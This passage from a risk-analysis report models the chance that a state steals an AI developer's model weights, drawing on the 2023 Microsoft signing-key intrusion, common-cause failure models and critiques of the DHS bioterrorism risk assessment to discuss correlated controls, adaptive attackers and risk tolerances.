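If several thefts are possible and they follow a Poisson distribution, a 50% chance of at least one corresponds to an expected number of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The expected number of public thefts is then 0.69 × 0.3 ≈ 0.21, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.21) ≈ 19%, compared with 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% if only one theft is possible. Two forecasters who agree about the danger could therefore appear to disagree if one publishes 50% for any theft and the other publishes 15% for a public theft.

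Delays in disclosure widen the gap. If the thefts that become public do so after 18 months, only those in the first three and a half years of a five-year question can count, which lowers the 19% to 14%.

The same calculation can also estimate total thefts from disclosed ones. If victims disclose 30% of thefts, a 41% chance of a disclosed theft implies an expected 0.53 disclosed thefts and 1.8 thefts in total, and so an 83% chance of at least one theft. The traders may have expected that, or they may have assumed that companies disclose most thefts, but they probably didn't reason about the price that carefully.

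The Hugging Face attack is a single event, so division is enough, and 7% / 0.3 gives an implied 23% chance that the models took the weights. But a 30% chance of confirmation seems too low for this attack, because OpenAI had already told the public that its models were responsible. If the chance of confirmation is 70%, the implied chance that the models took the weights is 10%.

The 30% combines at least two probabilities, that someone notices the theft and that someone then makes it public. Participants in Dean's second poll estimated something close to the first, a 46.9% chance that the government would learn of a theft within a month. If officials disclosed nearly two-thirds of the thefts they learned of, the result would be 30%. They might well disclose far fewer, since disclosing a theft reveals to the thief what the government knows.

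A question that settles as No is also weak evidence that nothing happened. In the example with at most one theft, an analyst who started at 50% and saw no confirmed theft by the deadline should update to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41%.

The forecasting site would still score the 50% forecast as if no theft had occurred. Over many such questions, forecasters would learn to predict disclosure, and their record would not show whether they can predict theft.

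Waiting longer to judge a forecast reduces the problem of hidden thefts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* includes a question on whether the United States or China will have built a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, judged on what is public as of 2038. The same delay for a question about weight theft would give a theft in 2029 ten years to surface. Forecasters would have to wait that long for their scores, though, and some thefts would stay hidden even then, as Koval's spying did for about sixty years.

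It would take less work to ask each forecaster for two numbers, the chance of a theft and the chance that a theft, if it happens, becomes public by a given date. Only the product of the two can be checked against events, but a developer deciding how much security to buy needs the first number. A forecaster who gives 50% and 30% and one who gives 15% and 100% both imply a 15% chance of a publicly known theft, but they would recommend very different defences.

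## The 2023 Microsoft signing-key theft and controls that fail together

A security level describes a whole defence, which a developer builds from separate controls such as logins, alarms and limits on outgoing traffic. An analyst who multiplies the controls' failure rates together assumes that they fail independently. The theft of a Microsoft signing key, one of the five cases in the count of state intrusions, shows how wrong that assumption can be.

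### One key, 22 organisations

The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, interviewed Microsoft, its main competitors and several victims.

When someone signs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a small piece of data that the user's browser presents so the user doesn't have to sign in again. The service signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who holds the key can make tokens that look genuine. A hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. In May 2023 the group began using it to forge tokens and read email. Because of a separate flaw, the key also worked on business and government accounts.

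The key and the flaw together let the group open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. It targeted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of every mailbox access, and its analysts had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual entries. The alert had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft cancelled the key later that month.

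Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses but still did not know how the group had obtained the key when the Board finished its review. In September 2023, Microsoft had named a crash dump (a snapshot that a computer saves when it fails) as the probable source. It then found no dump containing the key, but did not correct its statement until March 2024.

### Why so many controls failed at once

| Control | What it should have done | Why it failed |
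|---|---|---|
| Login checks | Keep outsiders out of accounts | A forged token stands in for a completed login |
| Key retirement | Make the 2016 key useless from March 2021 | Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys by hand after an outage linked to that work, and had not yet automated it |
| Alert for old keys | Warn staff that the key was still active | Microsoft had not built one |
| Separation of consumer and business accounts | Confine the key to consumer email | Microsoft listed both kinds of key in one place, and its software did not reliably tell them apart |
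| Detection of forged tokens | Flag tokens that Microsoft had not issued | Microsoft did not check tokens against a record of those it had issued |
| Logs of the signing system | Show how and when the key was taken | Microsoft did not have the necessary logs |
| Mailbox logs | Show customers the unusual access | Few victims, if any, besides the State Department had the premium licence |

Having the key was enough to defeat the login checks, and it would also have defeated any token check that relied only on the signature, because the signature was valid. Key retirement and the alert both failed because Microsoft had left manual processes in its consumer login system, which was designed more than 20 years earlier. Mixing consumer and business keys was a separate mistake, which Microsoft made while responding to customers' requests for a single list of keys.

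The Board traces all of this to a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, agrees in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, though he credits Microsoft with significant improvements. A weak culture is a plausible common cause, but it is hard to model because an investigator who already knows that the controls failed will easily find signs of it.

The mailbox log worked despite the stolen key because it recorded each access, however the intruder had logged in. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, re-enacted most of the attack and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the log.

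Other cloud companies already had some of the missing controls. Google, for example, reworked its systems after Operation Aurora to record as many credentials as possible when it issues them. As the Board argues, the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 with proper key rotation. But nobody knows how the group got that key, so it might have been able to get a newer one the same way.

The case shows that controls can fail together but not how often they do, because the Board reviews major incidents, and intrusions that a second control stopped rarely become major.

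### Three controls and one shared event

Suppose that three controls protect the same asset and that each fails in 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, all three fail together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks.

Now suppose that one event, such as the theft of a signing key, happens in 5% of attacks and defeats all three controls. Each control still fails 10% of the time overall, so an audit of any single control would find nothing different. The chance q that a control fails when the shared event has not happened must satisfy

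0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.10, so q = 5.26%.

As a Bayesian network, the example has four boxes, one for the shared event and one for each control. An arrow runs from the event to every control. The absence of arrows between the controls means that once the analyst knows whether the event has happened, the state of one control reveals nothing more about the others. Each box has a table of its probabilities given the boxes that point to it, and multiplying the tables gives the probability of any combination:

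P(S, A, B, C) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(B | S) × P(C | S).

S is the shared event, and A, B and C are the failures of the three controls. The chance that all three controls fail is the chance that they all fail and S occurs, plus the chance that they all fail and S does not occur.

| Shared event | Probability | Each control fails | All three fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
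| Does not happen | 95% | 5.26% | 0.015% | 0.014% |
| Total | 100% | 10% | | 5.01% |

The three controls fail together fifty times more often than they would if their failures were independent. A fourth control exposed to the same event would lower the probability that all of them fail only from 5.01% to 5.00%. One that the event does not affect, like the State Department's log, would lower it to 0.5%, even if that control also failed 10% of the time.

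If an investigator finds that control A has failed, the network raises the probability that the shared event has happened from 5% to 0.05 / 0.10 = 50%, and the probability that control B has also failed from 10% to 53%. Staged attacks that test both controls at once can help detect such links. In 200 of these tests, independent controls would fail together about twice and these linked ones about ten times. Tests at a single company would miss a link that appears only when an attacker captures something the testers leave alone, such as the signing key.

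### Beta factors, copulas and networks

Reactor engineers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s, because a power plant may have three emergency pumps that all stop for one reason. They call it common-cause failure. Their simplest tool is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. In the example, half of each control's 10% failure rate comes from the shared event, so β = 0.5. With Q for the overall failure rate, the chance that all three fail is

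β × Q + ((1 − β) × Q)³ = 0.05 + 0.05³ = 5.01%.

In the beta model, a failure event takes out either one control or the whole group, according to PTC's software manual *Common Cause Failure Models*. The alpha factor model also covers events that take out part of a group. Suppose that records for three controls show 100 failure events, of which 80 took out one control, 12 took out two and 8 took out all three. These events caused 80 + 24 + 24 = 128 individual failures, and 24 of them, or 19%, came from events that hit every control. If each control fails 10% of the time, such events defeat all three in 1.9% of attacks, and smaller failures that happen to coincide bring the total to about 2.1%. A beta model would treat all 48 shared failures as hitting the whole group and give 3.8%.

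Both models need a long record of failures in similar equipment, which the nuclear industry has. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on the most recent 15 years of failure reports from US reactors. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives the resulting factors for the US nuclear regulator. There seems to be no comparable public record for security controls.

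Even with such a record, the standard models would fit security badly because they assume that the components in a group are interchangeable. That is reasonable for three identical pumps but not for a login system, a traffic cap and an alarm. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that relaxes this assumption but still needs a probability for each combination of failures. It also cites an international database in which operators and maintenance account for a large part of common-cause failures. Microsoft's halted key replacement was an operator and maintenance failure too.

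A copula is a more general statistical tool that joins separate probability distributions into one. It lets the analyst choose how strongly they move together without changing any of them individually. In the common Gaussian version, each control gets a hidden score from a bell curve and fails when the score falls in the lowest 10%. The analyst sets the correlation between the scores. All three controls fail together in about 1.6% of attacks at a correlation of 0.5, and in about 3.5% at 0.75.

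Choosing the correlation takes many observations of the same controls under the same attacks, and even those may not be enough. In a copula with a correlation of 0.75, any two controls fail together 5.1% of the time, close to the 5.3% in the shared-event example. But all three fail together 3.5% of the time in the copula and 5.0% in the shared-event example, so data on pairs of controls can't be used to tell which model is right. A copula also doesn't identify why the controls fail together, so the developer can't use it to decide what to fix.

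Bayesian networks can represent why controls fail together. *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Wang, Neil and Fenton) rebuilds the whole FAIR calculation as a network and replaces its single susceptibility figure with a more detailed structure. In its example, an asset has three weaknesses and two controls, and one control can reduce several weaknesses. A control's effectiveness depends on its design and on how widely the firm has deployed it, so a badly deployed control leaves several weaknesses open at once. The earlier *Incorporating FAIR into Bayesian Network for Numerical Assessment of Loss Event Frequencies* (Le, Chen and colleagues, 2018) modeled only how often losses occur, for threats to smart electricity grids.

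Wang and colleagues also checked the calculations of the Open Group's spreadsheet tool for FAIR against a simulation of a million samples. The two agreed when the inputs had the triangular shape the tool is designed for, but the tool did badly when the loss frequency had a long tail of extreme values. In one such test, the loss that only one year in a hundred would exceed was 42,892 in the simulation, 43,254 in the network and 29,705 in the spreadsheet. Neil and Fenton are affiliated with Agena, whose commercial software ran the networks, but others could repeat the benchmark because it is an ordinary simulation.

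A network can run on very little data, because Wang and colleagues allow experts to supply the probabilities. However, the experts may have to make many judgements. A control that depends on three yes-or-no events needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and each further event doubles the number. Analysts usually reduce the number by assuming that certain events defeat a control outright.

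### A network for an AI developer

Suppose the invented developer from the FAIR analysis protects its weights with access rules on the servers, a cap on outgoing traffic and an alarm that its security team monitors. A state campaign copies the weights only if all three controls fail. Each control fails in 10% of campaigns from causes that affect it alone, and each of three other events can defeat more than one control. All the figures are illustrative.

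| Shared event | Chance per campaign | Access rules | Traffic cap | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker controls the identity system, which decides who is logged in as whom | 4% | Fail | Fail | Fails |
| The attacker recruits or impersonates a server administrator | 3% | Fail | Fail | Not affected |
| The attacker controls the cloud supplier | 2% | Fail | Fail | Fails |

An attacker who compromises the identity system can also switch off the alarm by posing as a member of the security team, which signs in through that system. Server administrators have no rights over the alarm.

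If the three events are independent of one another, a theft can happen in three ways:

- The identity system or the supplier falls: 1 − 0.96 × 0.98 = 5.92%.
- Neither falls, but an administrator does and the alarm fails by itself: 0.9408 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.28%.
- No shared event happens and all three controls fail separately: 0.9408 × 0.97 × 0.001 = 0.09%.

The total is 6.3%, which can replace the guessed susceptibility in the FAIR analysis. With that analysis's average of 1.42 campaigns a year, the yearly chance of theft is 8.6%. Multiplying the controls' overall failure rates (18% each for the access rules and the cap, 15% for the alarm) would instead give a susceptibility of 0.5% and a yearly chance of 0.7%.

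| New evidence | Susceptibility |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3% |
| Access rules fail by themselves in 5% of campaigns instead of 10% | 6.2% |
| The alarm fails by itself in 5% of campaigns instead of 10% | 6.1% |
| Server administrators can also switch off the alarm | 8.8% |
| The chance of losing the cloud supplier is 5% instead of 2% | 9.2% |
| The chance of losing the identity system is 10% instead of 4% | 12.2% |
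| The alarm has its own logins, outside the identity system | 2.8% |

Most security audits test controls individually, which hardly changes the estimate. Finding out whether the alarm has its own login credentials cuts the estimate by more than half, and an engineer could check that by looking at how the system works.

The chance of losing the identity system matters just as much and is harder to establish. Evidence would include the results of staged attacks on that system, where the developer stores its signing keys, and how often it replaces them. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping logs of key access for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. Recent acquisitions also matter. In 2021 Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought, probably after compromising his device before the purchase. Once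 inside, the group looked for documents about identity systems. An estimate based on accidental failures would be too low because attackers seek out these shared systems.

Developers that use the same cloud supplier could also lose their weights in the same breach. Suppose five developers each face a 2% yearly chance of theft through their supplier. With five separate suppliers, the chance that at least one developer suffers such a theft in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If all five use the same supplier, the chance is 2%, but all five could lose their weights at once. The 20 developer-years without a confirmed theft would then count as only four years of evidence about theft through the supplier, and the upper bound on its yearly rate from the rule of three would be 0.75 instead of 0.15.

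### Whether the links are only guesses

The 6.3% is little more than the sum of two guesses, 4% for the identity system and 2% for the supplier. The three-control example has the same weakness, since an input of 5% gave a result of 5.01%. Without a record like the one for reactors, the arithmetic doesn't improve our knowledge of how often shared events happen, and the diagram may make the guesses look better founded than they are.

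The objection is right about the numbers, but leaving out the links means assuming independence, which is also a guess: that the shared event never happens. If three controls each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail could be anywhere from zero to 10%, depending on how they are linked. Assuming independence gives 0.1%, which is correct to within a factor of two only if the shared event happens in fewer than about one attack in 1,000. A developer whose staff, servers and alarms all rely on one identity system would struggle to justify that claim for attacks by a capable state.

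Assuming that controls fail independently usually makes a developer that relies on layers of defence look safer, but not when an attacker needs only one of several routes, as in the earlier example with RAND's scores. Controls can also compensate for each other, for example when one alarm makes staff check everything else more carefully, and all three could then fail together less often than independence implies.

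Bäckström and colleagues look for a middle way between giving redundancy full credit, which they say keeps analysts "ignorant and optimistic", and giving it none, which makes it impossible to tell which safety investments are worth the money. For security controls, that could mean using a range for how often the shared event happens instead of a single figure. If the event happens in 1% to 8% of attacks, all three controls fail together in 1.1% to 8% of them. That range is too wide to show how safe the weights are. But anywhere within it, a fourth control that depends on the same identity system lowers the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points, while one with separate logins that also fails 10% of the time cuts it by 90%.

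## The US bioterrorism risk assessment and attackers who adapt

In the network for the invented developer, a state campaign had a 4% chance of capturing the identity system, however well the developer guarded everything else. But real attackers look at the defences before choosing how to attack. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced this problem on a far larger scale when it tried to assign probabilities to the choices of terrorists with biological weapons.

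A presidential directive of April 2004 ordered an assessment of biological threats every two years, to guide spending on biodefence. The Department of Homeland Security hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, and completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006. It also asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The Council's committee published its findings in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008).

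### Seventeen steps to an attack

DHS borrowed its method from nuclear safety, where engineers use event trees to follow an accident from the first fault onwards. An event tree starts from one event and branches at every later step, and each branch has a probability that may depend on the branches before it. A path from start to finish is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. As an invented example, suppose a group picks an office building with probability 10%, then anthrax with probability 5%, and then escapes detection with probability 50%. The scenario has a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25%. If the attack would kill 20,000 people, the scenario adds 50 expected deaths to the total for anthrax.

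*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the review by the Council, which is part of the National Academies, reconstructs the real tree. It had 17 steps. Twelve were the terrorists' choices, such as how often to attack, which of eight kinds of target to hit, which of 28 biological agents to use and how to spread it. The other five were chances for the authorities to stop or detect the attack. DHS solved the tree separately for each agent. The smallest tree it reported had 1,184 scenarios and the largest had 192,928, and a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion.

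The probabilities came from experts, most of whom seem to have worked for Battelle. For each branch, a group agreed on an expected probability and, reportedly, a range around it. A computer then drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges for each agent and combined them with estimates of deaths. The main result ranked the 28 agents by expected deaths, with a 5th and a 95th percentile for each.

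### What the reviewers found

The committee's main objection was that DHS had modelled a terrorist's decision in the same way as an earthquake. It wrote that in a problem this complex, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". An expert who supplies that probability directly has to work out what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and how the attacker would respond to every American defence. The committee saw no evidence that anyone had done this. The probabilities were also fixed, so if scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the estimated chance of terrorists choosing it would stay the same.

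It also found plain mathematical errors. Suppose that a group has carried out one successful attack and then evades capture before each further attack with probability λ. The expected number of attacks is

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ),

which is 10 when λ is 0.9. The formula DHS used gives 1.25, and a replacement that Battelle offered during the review gives 91. DHS multiplied the expected deaths by this number, so the error went straight into the results. The committee chose 0.9 as an illustration, and the error is smaller at lower values.

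DHS then divided every result by a constant that made the 28 averages add up to 1, and did not report the constant. The committee pointed out that if the United States developed cheap detectors that cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, none of the published figures would change. An official could see which agent ranked highest but not whether any agent justified the cost of a vaccine.

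The committee also criticized the assessment for unnecessary detail and advised DHS to ask experts for single probabilities instead of ranges. An expert who thinks a branch is equally likely to have a 10% or a 30% chance can enter 20%, because the range doesn't affect the expected outcome of a single attack. The committee found that the models of how disease spreads needed data that did not exist for any agent on the list.

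The committee concluded that nobody should use the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected these faults, and that its rankings were probably "biased or skewed by a magnitude that cannot be assessed". DHS (2008) responded to a draft with a technical review, and a public DHS statement promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later updates. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) judged that nothing in the 2008 update would change the findings.

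Their weakest argument is that the method would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant, because experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and the choice of weapon, and multiplying these gives a tiny risk. Any one detailed scenario is improbable, but an event tree adds up the risks of all of them. The danger is that experts leave out the scenario the attacker will choose, or estimate its probability without considering how attractive it is to the attacker.

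Congress asked for a wider review, which the National Research Council published as *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The review accepted the department's general framework, in which risk is some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. But it found no DHS method good enough to support decisions, except for natural disasters, because nobody had tested whether the methods were valid and reliable. It recommended that DHS strengthen its expertise in risk analysis and social science, and use the framework while "fully appreciating the complexity involved with each term in the case of terrorism".

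### Can experts give probabilities for a thinking opponent?

In practice, analysts often turn f(T,V,C) into a product:

risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × consequence.

FAIR has the same structure but uses a frequency instead of the chance of an attack. Barry Ezell and four co-authors defended this approach to terrorism risk in *Risk Analysis* in 2010. They argued that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, whether the threat is a terrorist, a storm or a failing pump. They called expected loss a useful first indicator of risk but thought no single method was likely to be enough.

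A probability can reasonably express a defender's belief about what an attacker will do, just as a chess player can give a 60% chance to an opponent's next move. But when the defender uses that probability to choose a defence, the choice can change the attacker's move. Gerald Brown, an operations researcher who had sat on the 2008 committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox based their reply on this problem. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who learns how the defender has ranked five possible attacks and picks the middle one, expecting strong defences against the top two and little success from the bottom two. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker responded to it. If the attacker instead picks the attack ranked first, any ranking, even a random one, predicts the attack correctly.

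Cox argued in 2008 that links between the formula's terms can reverse a risk ranking, as an invented example shows. A laboratory's alarm is off on 20% of days, and attackers strike on 20% of days, so multiplying gives a successful attack on 4% of days. But if the attackers can tell when the alarm is off and strike only then, they succeed on 20% of days. A warehouse's alarm is off on 40% of days, and attackers who can't tell when it is off strike on 40% of days, so they succeed on 16%. Multiplying therefore makes the warehouse look four times as risky as the laboratory, although the laboratory is riskier. The formula would be correct if it used the chance of success given the attacks that actually happen, which is 100% at the laboratory, but an audit of the alarm would report 20%.

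Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can do research. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or from both to 200,000. A simple analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, so the defender protects only against that plan. But the attacker may find out in advance whether a plan will work.

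| Expected deaths | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each would work, and prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Defend B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Defend both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Defending only B is best if the attacker learns nothing, but much worse than splitting the protection if the attacker can investigate both plans. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means listing the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. In this example, that defence is the split. Splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending only B if the attacker knows nothing, so the advice depends on treating the attacker's research as a real possibility.

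Ezell answered that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. Both points are right, but neither shows how often the product misleads in practice.

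They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study for the claim that expert forecasts of political conflict are slightly worse than random guesses. This overstates the case against expert judgement, since Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments identified people who do much better than chance. Their warning that accuracy scores can mislead is more useful. A US military project to predict crises came close to its target of 80% accuracy with naive models that mostly assumed the present would continue, but such models miss every new conflict. Similarly, someone who predicts "no confirmed theft of weights" every year would be right until the first confirmed theft.

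### Models in which the attacker chooses

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the 2008 review, describes several ways to make the attacker's choice an output of the assessment. The cheapest is red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. It reveals weaknesses but does not show how to divide a budget among defences.

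A decision tree keeps most of the event tree but changes the attacker's steps. At those steps, the computer picks the branch with the highest expected damage instead of using probabilities entered by the analyst. Luck and the defender's actions remain uncertain events because the attacker is uncertain about them.

A three-stage model adds the defender's choices. The defender picks a set of defences d, the attacker sees them and picks an attack a, and the defender then limits the damage with a response m. Working backwards, the defender looks for

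min over d of [ max over a of ( min over m of remaining damage ) ].

The committee called this a very conservative model because it prepares the defender for the worst attack. If the attacker wants something other than maximum damage, the real result can only be better for the defender than the calculated one. A game-theory version draws the uncertain damage figures many times and counts how often each choice is best, so that threats nearly as bad as the worst also show up in the results.

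All of these models still need expert judgement. Someone has to estimate how well each attack would work and what the attacker can afford. The models only remove the need to guess the attacker's preferences separately from those estimates. The committee also admitted that one model alone might not be enough.

### Two routes into a developer

A small example shows what this changes for model weights. Suppose that attackers can reach a developer by phishing, meaning deceptive messages that trick staff into giving up passwords, or through a supplier. Phishing succeeds 20% of the time and accounts for 80% of past attacks. The supplier route succeeds 5% of the time and accounts for the other 20%. The average chance of success per attack is

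0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%.

The developer then issues hardware security keys, which cut the success of phishing to 2%. If attackers keep their old habits, the average falls to

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.6%.

An attacker who picks the best route now goes through the supplier and succeeds 5% of the time. The upgrade is still worth having, because the same attacker would have succeeded 20% of the time before it. But at the invented developer's average of 1.42 campaigns a year, the yearly chance of theft is 6.9%, nearly twice the 3.6% estimated from attackers' habits.

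| Chance of success per attack | Old habits continue | Attacker picks the best route |
|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | 17% | 20% |
| Phishing cut to 2% | 2.6% | 5% |
| Phishing then cut to 1% | 1.8% | 5% |
| Supplier route cut to 2.5% instead | 2.1% | 2.5% |

The last two rows matter more for spending decisions. An analyst who assumes attackers will keep their past habits would work on phishing again, because that gives the lower risk estimate (1.8% rather than 2.1%). If the attacker can choose another route, more work on phishing doesn't reduce the risk, while the same effort spent on the supplier halves it.

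Even the 5% may be too low, because it reflects the skill of whoever tried the supplier route in the past. Brown and Cox also illustrate this with invented figures, in which attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time overall and attacks of type B 11%. Elite teams had made nearly all their attempts with A, so its higher success rate may reflect their skill rather than a weak point in the defense.

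| Success rate | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite teams | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary teams | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with B. A defender who hardened A would push the elite teams towards B, which works for them nine times in ten. The same could happen at the developer if mostly criminals have tried attacking through the supplier and an intelligence service now does so.

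Game theory is useful when the attacker can't see the defence. Suppose that phishing still succeeds 20% of the time, and that the developer has one team of investigators who can watch only one route at a time and always stop an attack on it. If they watch phishing for a share p of the time, phishing succeeds 20% × (1 − p) of the time and the supplier route 5% × p. At p = 0.8, both succeed 4% of the time. Watching phishing more than that would make the supplier route more attractive, and watching it less would make phishing more attractive. The attacker's best reply to a team that might be on either route is to try phishing only 20% of the time, the opposite of the historical record. This frequency follows from the success rates, so it doesn't have to be guessed.

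### From terrorists to spies

The committee's main point applies to state theft of weights. An intelligence service can choose among all of RAND's attack routes, and it can see much of the defence in job advertisements, published security policies and supplier lists. Its interest should also grow with the value of the model. DHS's tree gave an agent the same probabilities however deadly it was. A FAIR analysis makes the same mistake if the analyst keeps last year's number of campaigns after the developer has trained a much more capable model.

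Spies, unlike terrorists, want to go unnoticed, so the chance of success alone is a poor guide to which route they will take. Suppose that, before any upgrade, the developer notices half of all phishing campaigns and a tenth of supplier campaigns. Let V be the value of the weights to the intelligence service and D the cost of exposure. A phishing campaign is then worth 0.20V − 0.5D and a supplier campaign 0.05V − 0.1D. The supplier route is better once D exceeds 0.375V, although it succeeds only a quarter as often. If D exceeds 0.5V, neither is worth trying. Better detection can therefore deter thefts even if it never stops an attack in progress. An analyst who doesn't know D can still use the highest success rate of any route as an upper limit on the chance that a single campaign succeeds.

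A terrorist attack also changes the conditions for any later attack, so the committee told DHS to drop the steps for how often a group attacks and for repeated attacks. Spies can fail unnoticed and try again, so an estimate of weight theft needs a frequency. Repetition also undermines the committee's advice to replace ranges with single probabilities, because the same 5% average can imply different risks over many campaigns. If ten independent campaigns each have exactly a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft is 40%. If it is equally likely that every campaign has a 10% chance of success or that none can succeed, the chance of at least one theft is 33%. If there is a 5% chance that the supplier has a flaw that makes every campaign succeed, and campaigns otherwise fail, ten campaigns have the same 5% chance as one.

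The developer's problem is easier in another respect. DHS had to compare 28 agents and eight kinds of target, each with its own death toll, but every route to the weights leads to a copy of the same file. The loss therefore hardly depends on the route, and the analyst can concentrate on the chances of success and detection. Algorithmic secrets are more like the bioterrorism case, because there are many of them and they differ in value.

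The attacker can also switch victims. The 2008 review describes how terrorists got a bomb onto Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 by checking a bag in at Malta, where security was minimal, and letting the airlines transfer it through Frankfurt to London. A state that wants a leading model from any developer can likewise target the least protected one. If the state's best attack on each of five developers has a 5% chance of success and one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, that developer is much safer, but the state can attack another and still have a 5% chance of getting a leading model with its next campaign.

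## How developers, regulators and RAND turn risk into security requirements

Risk tolerance is the highest probability of a stated harm that a decision-maker will accept. Whether a developer should cut a state's chance of successful theft from 5% to 1% depends on the developer's tolerance, which it can use in a short calculation of how strong its defence has to be. No leading developer or regulator seems to set its security requirements this way. They usually name the attackers a defence should stop, the controls it should contain, or both.

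### From a tolerance to a required defence

Suppose that a regulator will accept a 0.1% chance per year that someone causes a catastrophe with weights stolen from a particular developer. Suppose also that 5% of thefts would lead to such misuse, and that the developer faces 1.4 serious attempts a year, about as many as the invented developer in the FAIR analysis. Dividing the tolerance by the chance of misuse gives the number of thefts per year that the regulator can accept:

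0.1% / 5% = 0.02.

Dividing that by the number of attempts gives the highest acceptable chance of success per attempt:

0.02 / 1.4 = 1.4%.

The defence therefore has to stop 98.6% of serious attempts. Dean's 95% standard is too weak because it allows 1.4 × 0.05 = 0.07 thefts a year. That means a 7% yearly chance of at least one theft and a 0.35% yearly chance of catastrophic misuse, which is 3.5 times the tolerance.

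RAND's 2024 scores are too coarse to show whether a defence meets the target. The lowest band in that report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, covers attacks that succeed up to 20% of the time. Even if such a score described a whole operation, it could show only that the developer suffers no more than 0.28 thefts a year. That would allow a 24% chance of at least one theft and a 1.4% chance of catastrophic misuse, fourteen times the tolerance. Three barriers that each fail in 20% of attempts would all fail in 0.8% of attempts, which meets the target, but only if they fail independently.

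Staged attacks could in principle show that a defence stops 98.6% of attempts, but reaching 95% confidence would take about 210 attacks without a success, compared with 59 for Dean's standard. At the full OC4 budget of $10 million per attack, those 210 attacks would cost about $2.1 billion.

The target also moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Acceptable thefts per year | Highest acceptable chance of success per attempt | Is a 95% defence enough? |
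|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 1.4% | No |
| 1% of thefts lead to catastrophic misuse | 0.1 | 7.1% | Yes |
| 20% of thefts lead to catastrophic misuse | 0.005 | 0.36% | No |
| Ten attempts a year | 0.02 | 0.2% | No |
| The regulator tolerates 1% a year | 0.2 | 14% | Yes |
| Five developers share the 0.1% equally | 0.004 | 0.29% | No |

The chance of misuse has the least evidence behind it. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's weights led to no known catastrophe, but at the 5% threshold used in the rule of three, two harmless leaks are consistent with any chance of misuse up to 78%. Those models were also far weaker than today's.

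A risk tolerance means little unless the harm is defined. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the state's 2025 law on the most capable models, a single incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. A society might accept a 0.1% yearly chance of an incident that meets California's definition but strongly object to the same chance of harm on the scale Anthropic describes.

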